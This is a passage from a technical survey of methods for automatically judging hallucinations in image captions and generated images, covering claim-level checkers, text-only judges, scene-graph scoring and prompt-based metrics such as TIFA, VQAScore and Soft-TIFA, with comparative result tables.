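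Flagging a caption for any rejected claim also makes false alarms more likely as the number of claims grows. A judge that passes 90% of true claims and makes independent mistakes would pass a caption of 13 true claims only 25% of the time. Claim-level verdicts are best used to find and fix errors. If they are used to judge whole captions, accuracy should be measured at that level as well.

### UniHD

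*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added outside tools to claim-level judging. Its system, UniHD, runs four steps with a multimodal model (GPT-4V or Gemini Pro Vision).

The model first splits the caption into claims. For a generated image, it splits the prompt instead.

The model then writes queries for each claim. One prompt has it list the objects the claim mentions, and three others have it write questions about attributes, text in the image and facts. It returns "none" for any kind of query the claim doesn't need. For a claim about the colour of an athlete's uniform, it lists "athlete" and "uniform" as objects, asks what colour the uniform is, and returns "none" for text and facts. The attribute prompt forbids questions about counts and gives preference to questions about a single object.

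In the third step, the tools answer these queries in parallel. Grounding DINO detects objects from their names and returns a box for each one. MAERec reads text in the image, and a Google search looks up the factual questions. The attribute questions go back to GPT-4V or Gemini, because UniHD has no separate tool for them.

For the market caption, three bounding boxes around crates would be evidence against the claim "There are four crates". The question "Is the cat asleep?" would go to the same model that gives the final verdict, so if the model misreads the cat's eyes when it answers, it may well misread them again in the verdict.

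Finally, the model receives the image, all the claims and all the evidence. It labels each claim and then gives a reason. A worked example in the prompt shows how to use the boxes. In it, the detector has found four people on a beach, so "five people swimming" is a hallucination. The umbrella's box is centred 73% of the way across the picture and the two chairs' boxes at about 52% and 70%, which supports the claim that the umbrella is to the right.

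To test UniHD, Chen, Wang and colleagues built MHaluBench, which contains 200 captions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 images from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, with human labels for every claim. They compared UniHD with plain prompting, which gave the same models the claims but no tools. The table gives claim-level macro-F1, on which a perfect judge scores 100. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are right), and macro-F1 averages the F1 for hallucinated claims with the F1 for correct ones.

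| Material and judge | Plain prompt | Plain prompt with two examples | UniHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions and answers, GPT-4V | 75.0 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Captions and answers, Gemini Pro Vision | 62.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| Generated images, GPT-4V | 75.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Generated images, Gemini Pro Vision | 53.0 | 71.6 | 75.4 |

UniHD was the most accurate in every row, but adding two worked examples to a plain prompt improved accuracy at least as much as then adding UniHD's tools. Gemini flagged 24.6% of the hallucinated claims about generated images without examples, 53.9% with two examples, and 61.5% with UniHD.

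The tools raised GPT-4V's sensitivity on captions and answers from 80.0% with the two-example prompt to 85.3%, while specificity barely changed (78.4% to 77.7%). When the researchers merged the claim verdicts into verdicts on longer segments, UniHD's sensitivity rose to 91.0% and its specificity fell to 70.8%, as expected when a segment counts as hallucinated if any of its claims is rejected.

The tools helped most with text in the image and with facts, where a specialised text reader and a search engine supply information that the judge may lack. They helped little with attributes such as colour and action, probably because the judge itself answered those questions. The tools also brought new failures. In one case the judge accepted wrong evidence from a tool, and in another GPT-4V gave the wrong verdict despite correct evidence.

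These results don't measure how well UniHD extracts claims, because the experiments used claims that ChatGPT had already extracted for the benchmark. In ordinary use, UniHD has to split the caption into claims itself, and it can't catch an error in a claim it fails to extract.

### What has followed UniHD

Both models UniHD used as judges are now obsolete, and a newer test suggests that the choice of model matters more than the tools. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the UniHD method on a benchmark that also covers video and audio. The benchmark's captions came from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two large open models.

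Their own system also splits the text into claims. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro checks for objects, while GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-78B separately check other claims and vote. GPT-5.2 then weighs the votes and evidence and gives the final label. The results for captions were:

| Method | Model that gives the verdict | Sensitivity | Specificity | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 81.3% | 72.6 |
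| UniHD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 81.5% | 75.3 |
| Plain prompt | GPT-4.1 | 73.9% | 80.5% | 76.9 |
| UniHD | GPT-4.1 | 77.5% | 79.9% | 78.9 |
| OmniHallu | GPT-5.2 | 81.3% | 82.7% | 83.0 |

OmniHallu's stronger final model, GPT-5.2, accounts for its lead on captions. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1, the system's macro-F1 on captions fell to 78.4, slightly below UniHD with the same model, so OmniHallu's more elaborate design, with voting and a newer detector, gave no visible advantage over UniHD. They didn't test GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt, so it's unclear how much of OmniHallu's score required the other parts.

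They estimate the cost per item as follows, with the figures for the plain prompt and OmniHallu averaged over images, video and audio:

| Method | Calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, GPT-4.1 | 1 | 3 seconds | $0.02 |
| UniHD | 4–6 | 12 seconds | $0.08 |
| OmniHallu | 5–8 | 15 seconds | $0.12 |

For 10,000 captions, UniHD would cost about $800 and a plain prompt about $200. With GPT-4.1, UniHD's macro-F1 was two points higher than the plain prompt's. It usually makes sense to try a stronger judge before adding tools, and to add a tool only for a known weakness such as small text.

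Splitting the text into claims seems to help more than the vote. Without the split, OmniHallu's macro-F1 on captions fell from 83.0 to 75.0, compared with a 5.3-point loss from removing the vote. Some of the 8-point drop may come from the scoring. Without the split, the system judges the caption as a whole, but the benchmark scores individual claims, so even a correct verdict on a caption with both true and false claims will be wrong for some of them. GPT-4.1 split the text well, covering 96% of the claims that people had listed for a sample of image captions and prompts.

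Errors in relations between objects were the hardest to detect, followed by errors in events, attributes and objects. Most of the remaining mistakes on images involved small or partly hidden objects, or subtle differences in attributes. The scores may be too high, because Yang and colleagues kept only the items on which all three annotators agreed, which removed about 24% of the original sample. Ordinary captions will include more of these disputed cases.

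Whether captions or generated images are easier to judge probably depends on the judge and the choice of material, as results differ between the two benchmarks. In MHaluBench, GPT-4V did better on generated images, which Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute to their more uniform content, but Gemini did better on captions. In Yang and colleagues' test, every method scored slightly higher on captions.

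### Judges that never see the image

A language model without vision can still judge a caption if it has a written record of the image. Comparing the two texts takes little compute and avoids errors in visual perception, but the judgment depends on how accurate and complete the record is.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation), in which a text-only GPT-4 scores a model's response from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for relevance to the instruction. GPT-4 receives short captions of the image's regions, typically 21 per image, with the position and size of each region.

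*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pairs each of the 96 questions about images in MMHal-Bench with a human-written answer. GPT-4 receives the model's response, the human answer and a list of objects in the image, and gives a score from 0 to 6. One question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, and the human answer is that nobody is riding it, so GPT-4 can tell that "a woman" is wrong without the image.

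CLAIR applies the same idea to captions. It compares a new caption with human-written ones and returns a single score. *ClaimDiff-RL* argues that such scores don't show whether a better-rated caption is more accurate or just more cautious.

The evidence on MMHal-Bench is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on responses from two models. But *RLHF-V* (2023) found GPT-4's hallucination verdicts unreliable because the written records of the images were incomplete, and used human labels instead. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) disagreed with about 20% of the scores it checked and found errors in both directions. Those scores came from common wins and losses in its own experiments, so the 20% isn't an estimate for all responses. To address the errors, it gave GPT-4o the image along with the written record and left the rest of the prompt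 unchanged.

Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* how a judge with an incomplete record of an image can penalise correct extra detail. Suppose someone asks how many puppies are in a picture, and a model answers "There are four labradoodle puppies". The judge checks this against a caption that mentions four puppies on a light blue rug but not their breed, so it may mark the answer down for a true statement. In a real case from MMHal-Bench, a model answered that there were four people, two adults and two children. GPT-4 accepted the number but rejected the correct detail about adults and children, and scored the answer 1.

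A more lenient prompt doesn't solve this, because a judge that accepts details missing from the record would accept "labradoodle" but also a ball that isn't in the picture. With only the text, the judge can't tell which detail is invented.

Even when the record contains the answer, a weak language model may compare the texts badly. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a judge with only three billion parameters that compared claims about video frames with captions from a separate vision model. Under a strict prompt, it rejected all 40 claims, including one that said "squirrel" where the caption said "squirrel character". When the prompt told it to tolerate paraphrases, it rejected none. Stronger models should do better, but the result shows why a text-only judge needs testing on both true and false claims.

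Text-only judging is still used. *PLANE* (October 2026) gives a Llama model a detailed caption and a scene graph, a structured list of objects, their attributes and their relations. The model judges whether a new statement about the image is a hallucination, and the prompt includes an instruction to accept different words with the same meaning. This fuller record reduces the problem of true details missing from the text, but can't remove it.

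A reference caption does less harm when the judge can also see the image. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* lists the differences between a new caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the image. It can decide that either caption is right, that both are, or that neither is. "Labradoodle" would then count as a correct addition. However, the judge may never check an error that both captions share, because it isn't a difference between them.

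### PROVE's scene graphs

Prabhu and colleagues' alternative, PROVE (Programmatic VLM Evaluation), replaces the judge's overall score with a calculation. It starts from 5,000 photographs with human captions averaging 136 words. A language model had turned each caption into a scene graph, averaging about 41 entries. GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers for each image, and a short program to look up each answer in the graph. The researchers discarded any question whose program failed or returned a different answer, and further filters left 10,600 questions.

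To score a model's response, a small language model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, turns the response into a graph of the same kind. Truthfulness is the share of the response's entries that have support:

truthfulness = (1/n) × Σ I[max(s(t), v(t)) > 0.75]

The sum runs over each entry t in the response, and n is the number of entries. The similarity s(t) measures how close t is in meaning to the nearest entry in the image's graph, using vectors that represent their meanings. The value v(t) is Grounding DINO's estimate of whether the image itself supports t. The indicator I is 1 if the larger of s(t) and v(t) exceeds 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

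"There are four labradoodle puppies" gives three entries, for the puppies, their number and their breed. If all three are supported, truthfulness is 100%. Adding a false claim that the puppies are on a sofa would ideally lower it to 3/4, or 75%. PROVE calculates helpfulness separately, as the share of the correct answer's entries that the response contains, after removing what the question already provided. Correct extra detail therefore lowers neither score.

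The researchers compared these scores with human ratings of responses from four models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly with the human ratings:

| Method | Correlation for helpfulness | Correlation for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B as judge | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Prometheus-2 7B as judge | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| PROVE | 0.81 | 0.57 |

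PROVE did clearly better than the language-model judges, but those were small or inexpensive models. The comparison doesn't show how PROVE would compare with a strong multimodal judge given the image.

PROVE's truthfulness score is its weakest part, and also its most relevant measure of hallucination. It overestimates truthfulness by 11% on average, mainly because Grounding DINO wrongly counts claims as supported. Without that check of the image, PROVE underestimates truthfulness by 15%, because even a 136-word caption leaves out enough to make true details look false. The score's correlation with human judgments also drops from 0.57 to 0.39.

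Similarity in meaning is also an imprecise test, because a false statement can be close in meaning to a true one. LLaVA-1.5 answered that the bottom bricks of a wall were white when the reference answer said grey, and still received a truthfulness score of 86.4, higher than GPT-4o's average of 85.7 over the whole benchmark. A multimodal judge that compares "white" directly with the picture could reject it.

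PROVE also needs a detailed, accurate caption for every image, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a stream of new photographs. Its filters remove questions that are hard to verify, and models may hallucinate more on those questions.

### Comparing judges with and without information about the image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of judge on a related problem called mirage, where a model given a blank or unrelated image answers a question as if it had the right one. For example, a model might describe the colon in a completely black picture.

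The text-only judge, GPT-4o-mini, received only the response and checked it for any admission that the image was missing or invalid. The "image-aware" judge, GPT-5.5, also received the question and a short caption of each image the model was actually given. It answered four yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether the response acknowledged a problem with the image.

Human annotators labelled 420 responses without knowing the judges' verdicts. After adjustment to represent the full set of responses, the image-aware judge agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.628, and the text-only judge at 0.468. Their recall was nearly equal, at 95.7% and 96.1%, but the image-aware judge raised fewer false alarms. Of its flags, 60.4% were correct, compared with 48.3% for the text-only judge.

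These two judges differ in their underlying model as well as in what they can read. Ahmed and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini with the captions, which allows a comparison with the model held constant. Its result depends on how one treats garbled or empty responses:

| Judge | Kappa if garbled responses are not mirages | Kappa if they are |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, response only | 0.47 | 0.65 |
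| GPT-4o-mini, with captions | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5, with captions | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The captions raised GPT-4o-mini's kappa from 0.47 to 0.79 under the study's main rule (middle column), but made almost no difference under the other rule. The advantage of the image-aware set-up is therefore less certain than it appears from the headline comparison.

The task also differs from judging captions. A mirage judge decides whether a response is based on the image the model received, which usually depends on the image's general subject, while a caption judge may have to find one wrong number in an otherwise accurate description. GAVIE and MMHal-Bench give their text-only judges a record of the image, which Ahmed and colleagues' text-only judge didn't have.

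The captions in the mirage study were phrases of at most twelve words, with no findings or text from the image. Yet when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the images themselves, its verdict stayed the same for 97.9% of 12,000 responses. A phrase such as "chest X-ray" is often enough to show that a response about a colon has no basis, but a caption that brief would not help in checking how many crates a market stall has.

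## Judging a generated image against its prompt

A prompt exists before its image, so evaluators can turn it into questions once and reuse them for every image that any generator makes from it. With captions, a judge has to pick out the claims in each new one. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the questions cover seven elements: the bicycles, their number and colour, the cows, their number and material, and the position of the bicycles relative to the cows. Researchers disagree about whether to ask about these elements separately or all at once, and about how to combine the answers.

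### Separate questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has the language model GPT-3 write the questions. GPT-3 first lists the elements of the prompt, so "A photo of three dogs" gives "photo", "three" and "dogs". It then puts each element into one of 12 categories, such as counting or colour, and writes two questions about it. For "three", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the second with the choices 1 to 4. Another language model, UnifiedQA, answers the questions from the prompt alone, and a program drops any question that UnifiedQA and GPT-3 answer differently. In a check of 1,000 remaining questions, people found only seven unreasonable.

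The judge then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of right answers:

TIFA = (1/N) × Σ I[âᵢ = aᵢ]

N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the answer the prompt implies, âᵢ is the judge's answer, and I is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. An image with six matching answers out of seven scores 0.86, and the mismatched answer shows where to look for the error.

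Hu and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 800 images from five generators. The rank correlation was 0.60 with mPLUG as the judge, 0.49 with ViLT, a weaker judge, and 0.33 for CLIPScore. When mPLUG's answer didn't match the expected one, the image was usually wrong, but in a little under a quarter of these cases mPLUG had misread a correct image.

The questions can also make the judgment unreliable. If a judge answers "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?", either the colour or the motorcycle could be missing. If two questions ask what the vehicle is, the vehicle counts twice. A judge may also answer that there is no motorcycle, then answer that the motorcycle is blue. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to fix these problems with a method inspired by the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on the meaning of sentences.

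One method has a language model split the prompt into its smallest facts, write a yes-or-no question for each, and record which questions depend on which. "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?", so the program skips the color question if the judge answers that there is no motorcycle.

A skipped question can count as a failure, or the average can leave it out. If it counts as a failure, the score is

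DSG = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ × Π yⱼ)

where yᵢ is 1 if the judge answers "yes" to question i and 0 otherwise, and the product runs over the questions that i depends on. Suppose an image shows four white bicycles and no cows. The program asks about the bicycles, their number, their colour and the cows, and skips the other three questions. The score is 3/7, or 43%, if skipped questions count as failures, and 3/4, or 75%, if they don't. The first is closer to how people rated images for TIFA, since the raters' instructions treated a missing object's attributes and relations as missing too.

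Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts found that 96.5% of Cho and colleagues' questions were about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. Switching from TIFA's questions to Cho and colleagues' raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.43 to 0.57 when the judge was PaLI, a Google model, but lowered it slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44, when the judge was Instruct-BLIP.

PaLI also scored images far too high. It gave images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 an average score of 80.5%, while people answering the same questions gave them 59.1%. The gap was especially large when the prompt called for text in the image (83.7% against 50.8%), because PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the image contained any text. It was larger still for prompts by ordinary users of image generators (89.7% against 46.9%). Those prompts often include terms like "highly detailed" or "8k", and people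 disagree about whether an image has such qualities. Dropping questions about these qualities may be better than looking for a judge that can answer them.

### One question for the whole prompt

VQAScore does without separate questions. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the full prompt into a fixed question and used the probability of "Yes" as the score:

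VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

Unlike the match score described earlier, VQAScore doesn't divide by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Lin and colleagues argue that splitting a prompt into questions can destroy its meaning. From "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", the Davidsonian method produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which doesn't identify the person it asks about. They also object to counting yes-or-no answers. LLaVA-1.5, one of their judges, tended to answer "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose right answer was "No". A count treats a doubtful "Yes" the same as a confident one, while the probability of "Yes" can distinguish them. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) similarly criticizes judges that write out a score, because they often give something like 90 whether or not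 the image fits.

To compare the methods, Lin and colleagues used the same judge for each on Winoground, a test in which every item has two images and two captions. A method passes an item only if it picks the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions:

| Method | Items passed with LLaVA-1.5 | Items passed with CLIP-FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 15.5% | 16.0% |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 15.5% | 9.8% |
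| VQAScore | 29.8% | 46.0% |

Guessing passes 16.7% of items and people pass 85.5%. CLIP-FlanT5 is a judge that Lin and colleagues trained themselves.

Winoground's wording is unusually tricky, so it is a hard test for any method that splits sentences. On DrawBench, a set of simpler prompts for image generators, VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 had an AUROC of 82.2%, and the Davidsonian method with the same judge had 78.8%.

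A low VQAScore for the bicycles and cows could come from a missing bicycle, a brown cow that looks real, or a judge that marks the whole scene down for being strange, and the score doesn't show which.

### A probability for each element

Soft-TIFA uses separate questions, as TIFA does, but scores each one by the probability of the right answer, as VQAScore does. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed it in *GenEval 2* for a benchmark of 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements. Both the prompts and the questions come from templates, so every element gets exactly one question and no language model has to write the questions.

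There are two versions. If pᵢ is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer for element i, they are

Soft-TIFA AM = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ

Soft-TIFA GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean (AM) to estimate the share of elements that are right and the geometric mean (GM) to estimate whether the whole image is right. To score a generator on the full benchmark, they take the ordinary average of the AM or GM scores over all images.

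"Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" is one of their prompts. Suppose a generator draws five bicycles and gets everything else right, and the judge gives these invented probabilities:

| Question | Right answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Are there any bicycles in the image? | yes | 0.99 |
| How many bicycles are in the image? | four | 0.10 |
| What color are the bicycles? | white | 0.95 |
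| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | yes | 0.90 |
| Are there any cows in the image? | yes | 0.99 |
| How many cows are in the image? | three | 0.90 |
| Are the cows plastic? | yes | 0.92 |

The probabilities add up to 5.75, so the arithmetic mean is 5.75 ÷ 7 = 0.82. Their product is 0.069, and its seventh root, the geometric mean, is 0.68. The image fails an all-must-pass test, which requires every probability to be above 0.5. Soft-TIFA doesn't apply this test, but in Kamath and colleagues' human labels, an image is correct only if a person ticked every element.

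The three rules can disagree about other images as well:

| The seven probabilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | All above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.10, the rest from 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.68 | No |
| All at 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Two near zero, the rest at 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.01 | No |

The arithmetic mean doesn't distinguish the first image, which has one clear error, from the second, for which the judge's answers are all mildly uncertain. The third row is a real example, an image that Flux.1-dev generated from the same prompt. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave a probability below one in ten million that the number of bicycles was right, and likewise for the number of cows.

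The geometric mean is sensitive to how sure the judge is of an error. If the probability of "four" fell from 0.10 to 0.001, the geometric mean would drop from 0.68 to 0.35, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. The geometric mean also depends on prompt length. With one element at 0.10 and the rest at 1, it is 0.46 for a prompt of three elements and 0.79 for one of ten, so an image with one likely error passes a fixed threshold more easily when the prompt is long. Requiring every element to pass gives the same verdict for both prompts, but it ignores the judge's uncertainty, and a single misreading is enough to reject a good image.

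The geometric mean is also not the probability that the whole image is right. If the judge's probabilities were accurate and independent, that probability would be their product, which is about 7% for the image with five bicycles. This is one reason to be careful with benchmark averages. People found 31.0% of images by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fully correct, but the model's average geometric mean was 44.6%. Its average arithmetic mean was 82.8%, much closer to the 84.4% of elements that people found correct.

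### The GenEval 2 comparison

For ranking images, the geometric mean did well. Kamath and colleagues collected human labels for images from eight generators and measured how well each method separated the fully correct images from the others. The table gives the AUROC:

| Judge | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA AM | Soft-TIFA GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.6% | 92.4% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0% | 88.1% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
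| Qwen2-VL | 89.8% | 87.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 90.6% |

The two Soft-TIFA columns use the same answers from the same judge, so the 1.5-point gain with Qwen3-VL-8B comes entirely from how those answers are combined. It makes sense that the geometric mean does better here, because human labelers marked an image wrong if even one element was wrong. If they had instead rated overall closeness to the prompt, the arithmetic mean might have done better.

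GPT-4o is the exception, since VQAScore slightly beat Soft-TIFA when GPT-4o was the judge. Kamath and colleagues point out that GPT-4o is a closed model and that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what its reported probabilities represent. Still, the result means that asking separate questions isn't better for every judge.

Much of Soft-TIFA's advantage came from images made with expanded prompts. Many generators work better if a language model first rewrites a short prompt into a detailed description, and the study included images made both ways. The judge always received the original prompt. With Qwen3-VL-8B, Soft-TIFA GM led VQAScore by only 0.7 points on images from the original prompts (94.2% against 93.5%), but by 3.9 points on images from the expanded ones. Expanded prompts add scenery and other details missing from the original, and these may distract a judge more when it assesses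 the whole image at once.

Asking separate questions did much worse than the alternative in Lin and colleagues' test but mostly did better in this one. Three things were different: the judges had improved, Soft-TIFA scores probabilities instead of counting answers, and its questions come from templates, so they can't turn into nonsense. The advantage of templates won't carry over to ordinary use, where a language model has to write the questions for whatever a user types. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 human annotations and found that a scoring method could do better than others in one setting and worse in another, so neither test should decide which method to use for a new kind of prompt.

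The GenEval 2 prompts are also narrow. They draw on 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), six positions, three verbs and the numbers two to seven. They never ask for written text, an artistic style, a facial expression or the absence of something, and they contain no pronouns or comparisons. Even within this vocabulary, the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, had trouble with the verbs "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over". For the four best generators, people accepted 65.0% of these actions on average, while its average score was 31.4%.

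The newest generator in the study was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. By late 2026 researchers were testing much newer ones, such as GPT-Image 2.5 in *GenOlympiad* (2026), and an AUROC measured on older images may not hold for images from these models. Soft-TIFA remains in use. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports scores from two judges, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, which answer the same questions. Using a second judge is an easy precaution, because an improvement that appears in only one judge's scores may be a quirk of that judge.

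### Facts that the prompt does not mention

For the prompt "A molecule of methane", TIFA generates questions about whether the image contains a molecule and what the object is. An image with three hydrogen atoms around the carbon passes, although methane has four. The prompt doesn't mention the number of hydrogen atoms, so no question about it can come from the prompt alone.

Lim, Choi and Shim (2024), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, built I-HallA, a benchmark for hallucination in generated images. Ten graduate students collected 200 prompts from science and history textbooks, mostly figure captions, along with the correct figures. For each prompt, GPT-4o received the correct figure and an image generated by DALL-E 3, and explained what made each one right or wrong. The students corrected the explanations, and GPT-4o turned them into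 five multiple-choice questions per prompt, which the students also reviewed. One question asks how many hydrogen atoms are attached to the central atom.

To score a new image, GPT-4o answers the five questions, and the score is the share it gets right. DALL-E 3's methane molecule scored 0.2, because only the answer about the spacing of the atoms was right. The table gives average scores, along with the share of images for which all five answers were right:

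| Images | Science, average | History, average | Science, all five right | History, all five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.40 | 0.58 | 8% | 11% |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 23% | 13% |
| Correct figures | 0.86 | 0.87 | 52% | 53% |

About half of the correct figures fail the all-must-pass rule. Either some questions are bad or GPT-4o misreads the figures, and in both cases the rule is too strict for this benchmark.

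The students made ten images per prompt with each generator and kept the one with the most obvious factual error. The table therefore shows how well I-HallA detects selected failures, not how accurate the generators' typical images are. An ordinary DALL-E 3 image would presumably score higher. These prompts are also easier for newer generators. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) reused the benchmark and remarks that strong GPT and Gemini image models already encode most of the facts in it.

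A deeper problem is that GPT-4o both writes the questions and answers them. The students' review should have caught most false statements, but it is less likely to have caught missing questions. If GPT-4o doesn't detect that the bonds in a molecule have the wrong angle, it won't write a question about the angle, and it won't detect the error in later images either. An image with that error then gets a high score because no question tests for it.

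The circularity also makes it hard to compare judges. Lim and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is the best judge for I-HallA, partly because it gives the correct figures the highest scores. InstructBLIP is clearly unsuitable, since it scored DALL-E 3's failures (0.63) above the correct history figures (0.59). But GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, came close to it on the correct figures (0.84 in science and 0.87 in history).

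Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's scores and those of 53 people who answered the same five questions about each of ten images. This is good evidence that GPT-4o scores such images much as people do, although ten images is a small sample. It doesn't show whether the questions cover the errors that matter, because nobody asked the participants what else was wrong. In a more independent test, chemists and historians would mark errors without seeing the questions, and researchers would then count how many of those errors the questions catch.

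### FineGRAIN's failure categories

Another approach starts from the mistakes that generators tend to make. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, sorted users' complaints into 27 categories and wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each. They generated images with Flux and four Stable Diffusion models, and a person marked each image as a success or a failure in its category. Some examples, with the share of Flux's images that succeeded:

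| Category | Prompt, shortened | Question for the judge | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | A red sheep driving a white car | What color is the sheep? What color is the car? | 93% |
| Anatomy | A close-up of a hand holding an object | Are there any anatomical deformities? | 53% |
| Negation | A park without trees, grass, children or animals | Are there trees? Is there grass? | 25% |
| Opposite relation | A unicorn riding a man | How are the man and the unicorn related? | 7% |
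| Counting | Two red apples and three yellow bananas | Count how many apples are there? | 0% |
| Long text | A signpost with several sentences on it | What does the text say? | 0% |

A language model, Llama3-70B, fills in a question template for the category. The judge answers from the image, usually without seeing the prompt. Llama3 then compares the answer with the prompt and returns a verdict, a score and an explanation. For a welcome sign with altered wording, the explanation identified the words the generator had added.

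Most of these questions are open, so they don't reveal the right answer. Hayes and colleagues found that showing the judge the prompt made it worse in some categories, because it became more likely to confirm whatever the prompt described. VQAScore always shows the judge the prompt. For "A person hitting a hard drum that has sand on the drum", only one of five images correctly showed the sand flying up. VQAScore gave that image 0.909, lower than two of the wrong ones (0.954 and 0.967). FineGRAIN passed only the correct image.

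On average, FineGRAIN with Molmo-72B as the judge agreed with the human labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore when every image scoring above 0.9 counted as a success. In a separate comparison of judges, each with questions tailored to the category, Molmo-72B reached 76.5%, InternVL3-78B 75.5% and Pixtral-124B 74.2%. These differences are too small to rank the three judges.

These figures are less impressive than they look because most of the images were failures. Averaged over the five generators, only about a third of the images succeeded, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the human labels about 67% of the time on the whole collection. Hayes and colleagues say they limited the comparison with VQAScore to prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and one failed, which would change this baseline. But they also report near-human performance on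 counting and long text, two categories in which people marked every image as a failure. A judge could get a perfect result there by rejecting every image. Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would show how much of the agreement reflects skill.

The categories are still a useful list of things to test. They cover much of what GenEval 2 leaves out, such as negation, written text and unlikely relations. But some are too vague to judge reliably. FineGRAIN's verdict differed from the human label on more than half of the "surreal" images, and people might well disagree with each other about those too.

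### What questions from the prompt miss

If the image of the bicycles and cows also contains a red fire engine, all seven answers can still be right, and TIFA and Soft-TIFA will then give the image full marks. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) proposes using the word hallucination for this kind of unrequested content, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or a rider on "a horse". This definition is broader than the rule given earlier, which counts only additions that conflict with the prompt. Questions about the requested objects miss additions of either kind, because the answer to "Are there apples in the bowl?" is "yes" whether or not there are also oranges.

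A judge can look for additions by listing the prominent objects in the image before it sees the prompt. A language model can then compare the list with the prompt and report any conflicts. The list is a kind of caption, so it may contain hallucinations or leave things out. It needs testing on images with known additions.

The judge should also be asked separate questions about styles the prompt didn't request. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* had InternVL3.5-38B answer four yes-or-no questions about such styles for every image, regardless of the prompt.

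Malformed bodies are a similar case. Kamath and colleagues' instructions to annotators include an image for the prompt "Two dogs" in which one dog has two faces. The image matches the prompt, because there are two dogs, but it isn't a good image. Annotators therefore answered a separate question about whether the objects were well formed, which doesn't count toward the benchmark's scores. Soft-TIFA has no question about faces, so the image can still get full marks.

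*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) judges each image with two separate calls to GPT-5.4, each of which returns a score from 0 to 10 and a list of problems. One prompt covers only whether the image satisfies the user's request. The other has a checklist for extra or missing limbs, floating or merged objects, wrong relative sizes and garbled letters. An extra finger limits the score to 4 or 5. Separate calls prevent a well-drawn image from making up for a mismatch with the prompt. The judge in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) gives each image 56 scores.

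A judge can miss a defect even when asked about it. Hayes and colleagues report that their judges often overlooked distorted anatomy despite direct questions about it, and sometimes dismissed the distortions they did detect as optical illusions.

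## Choosing a judge by how well it detects hallucinations

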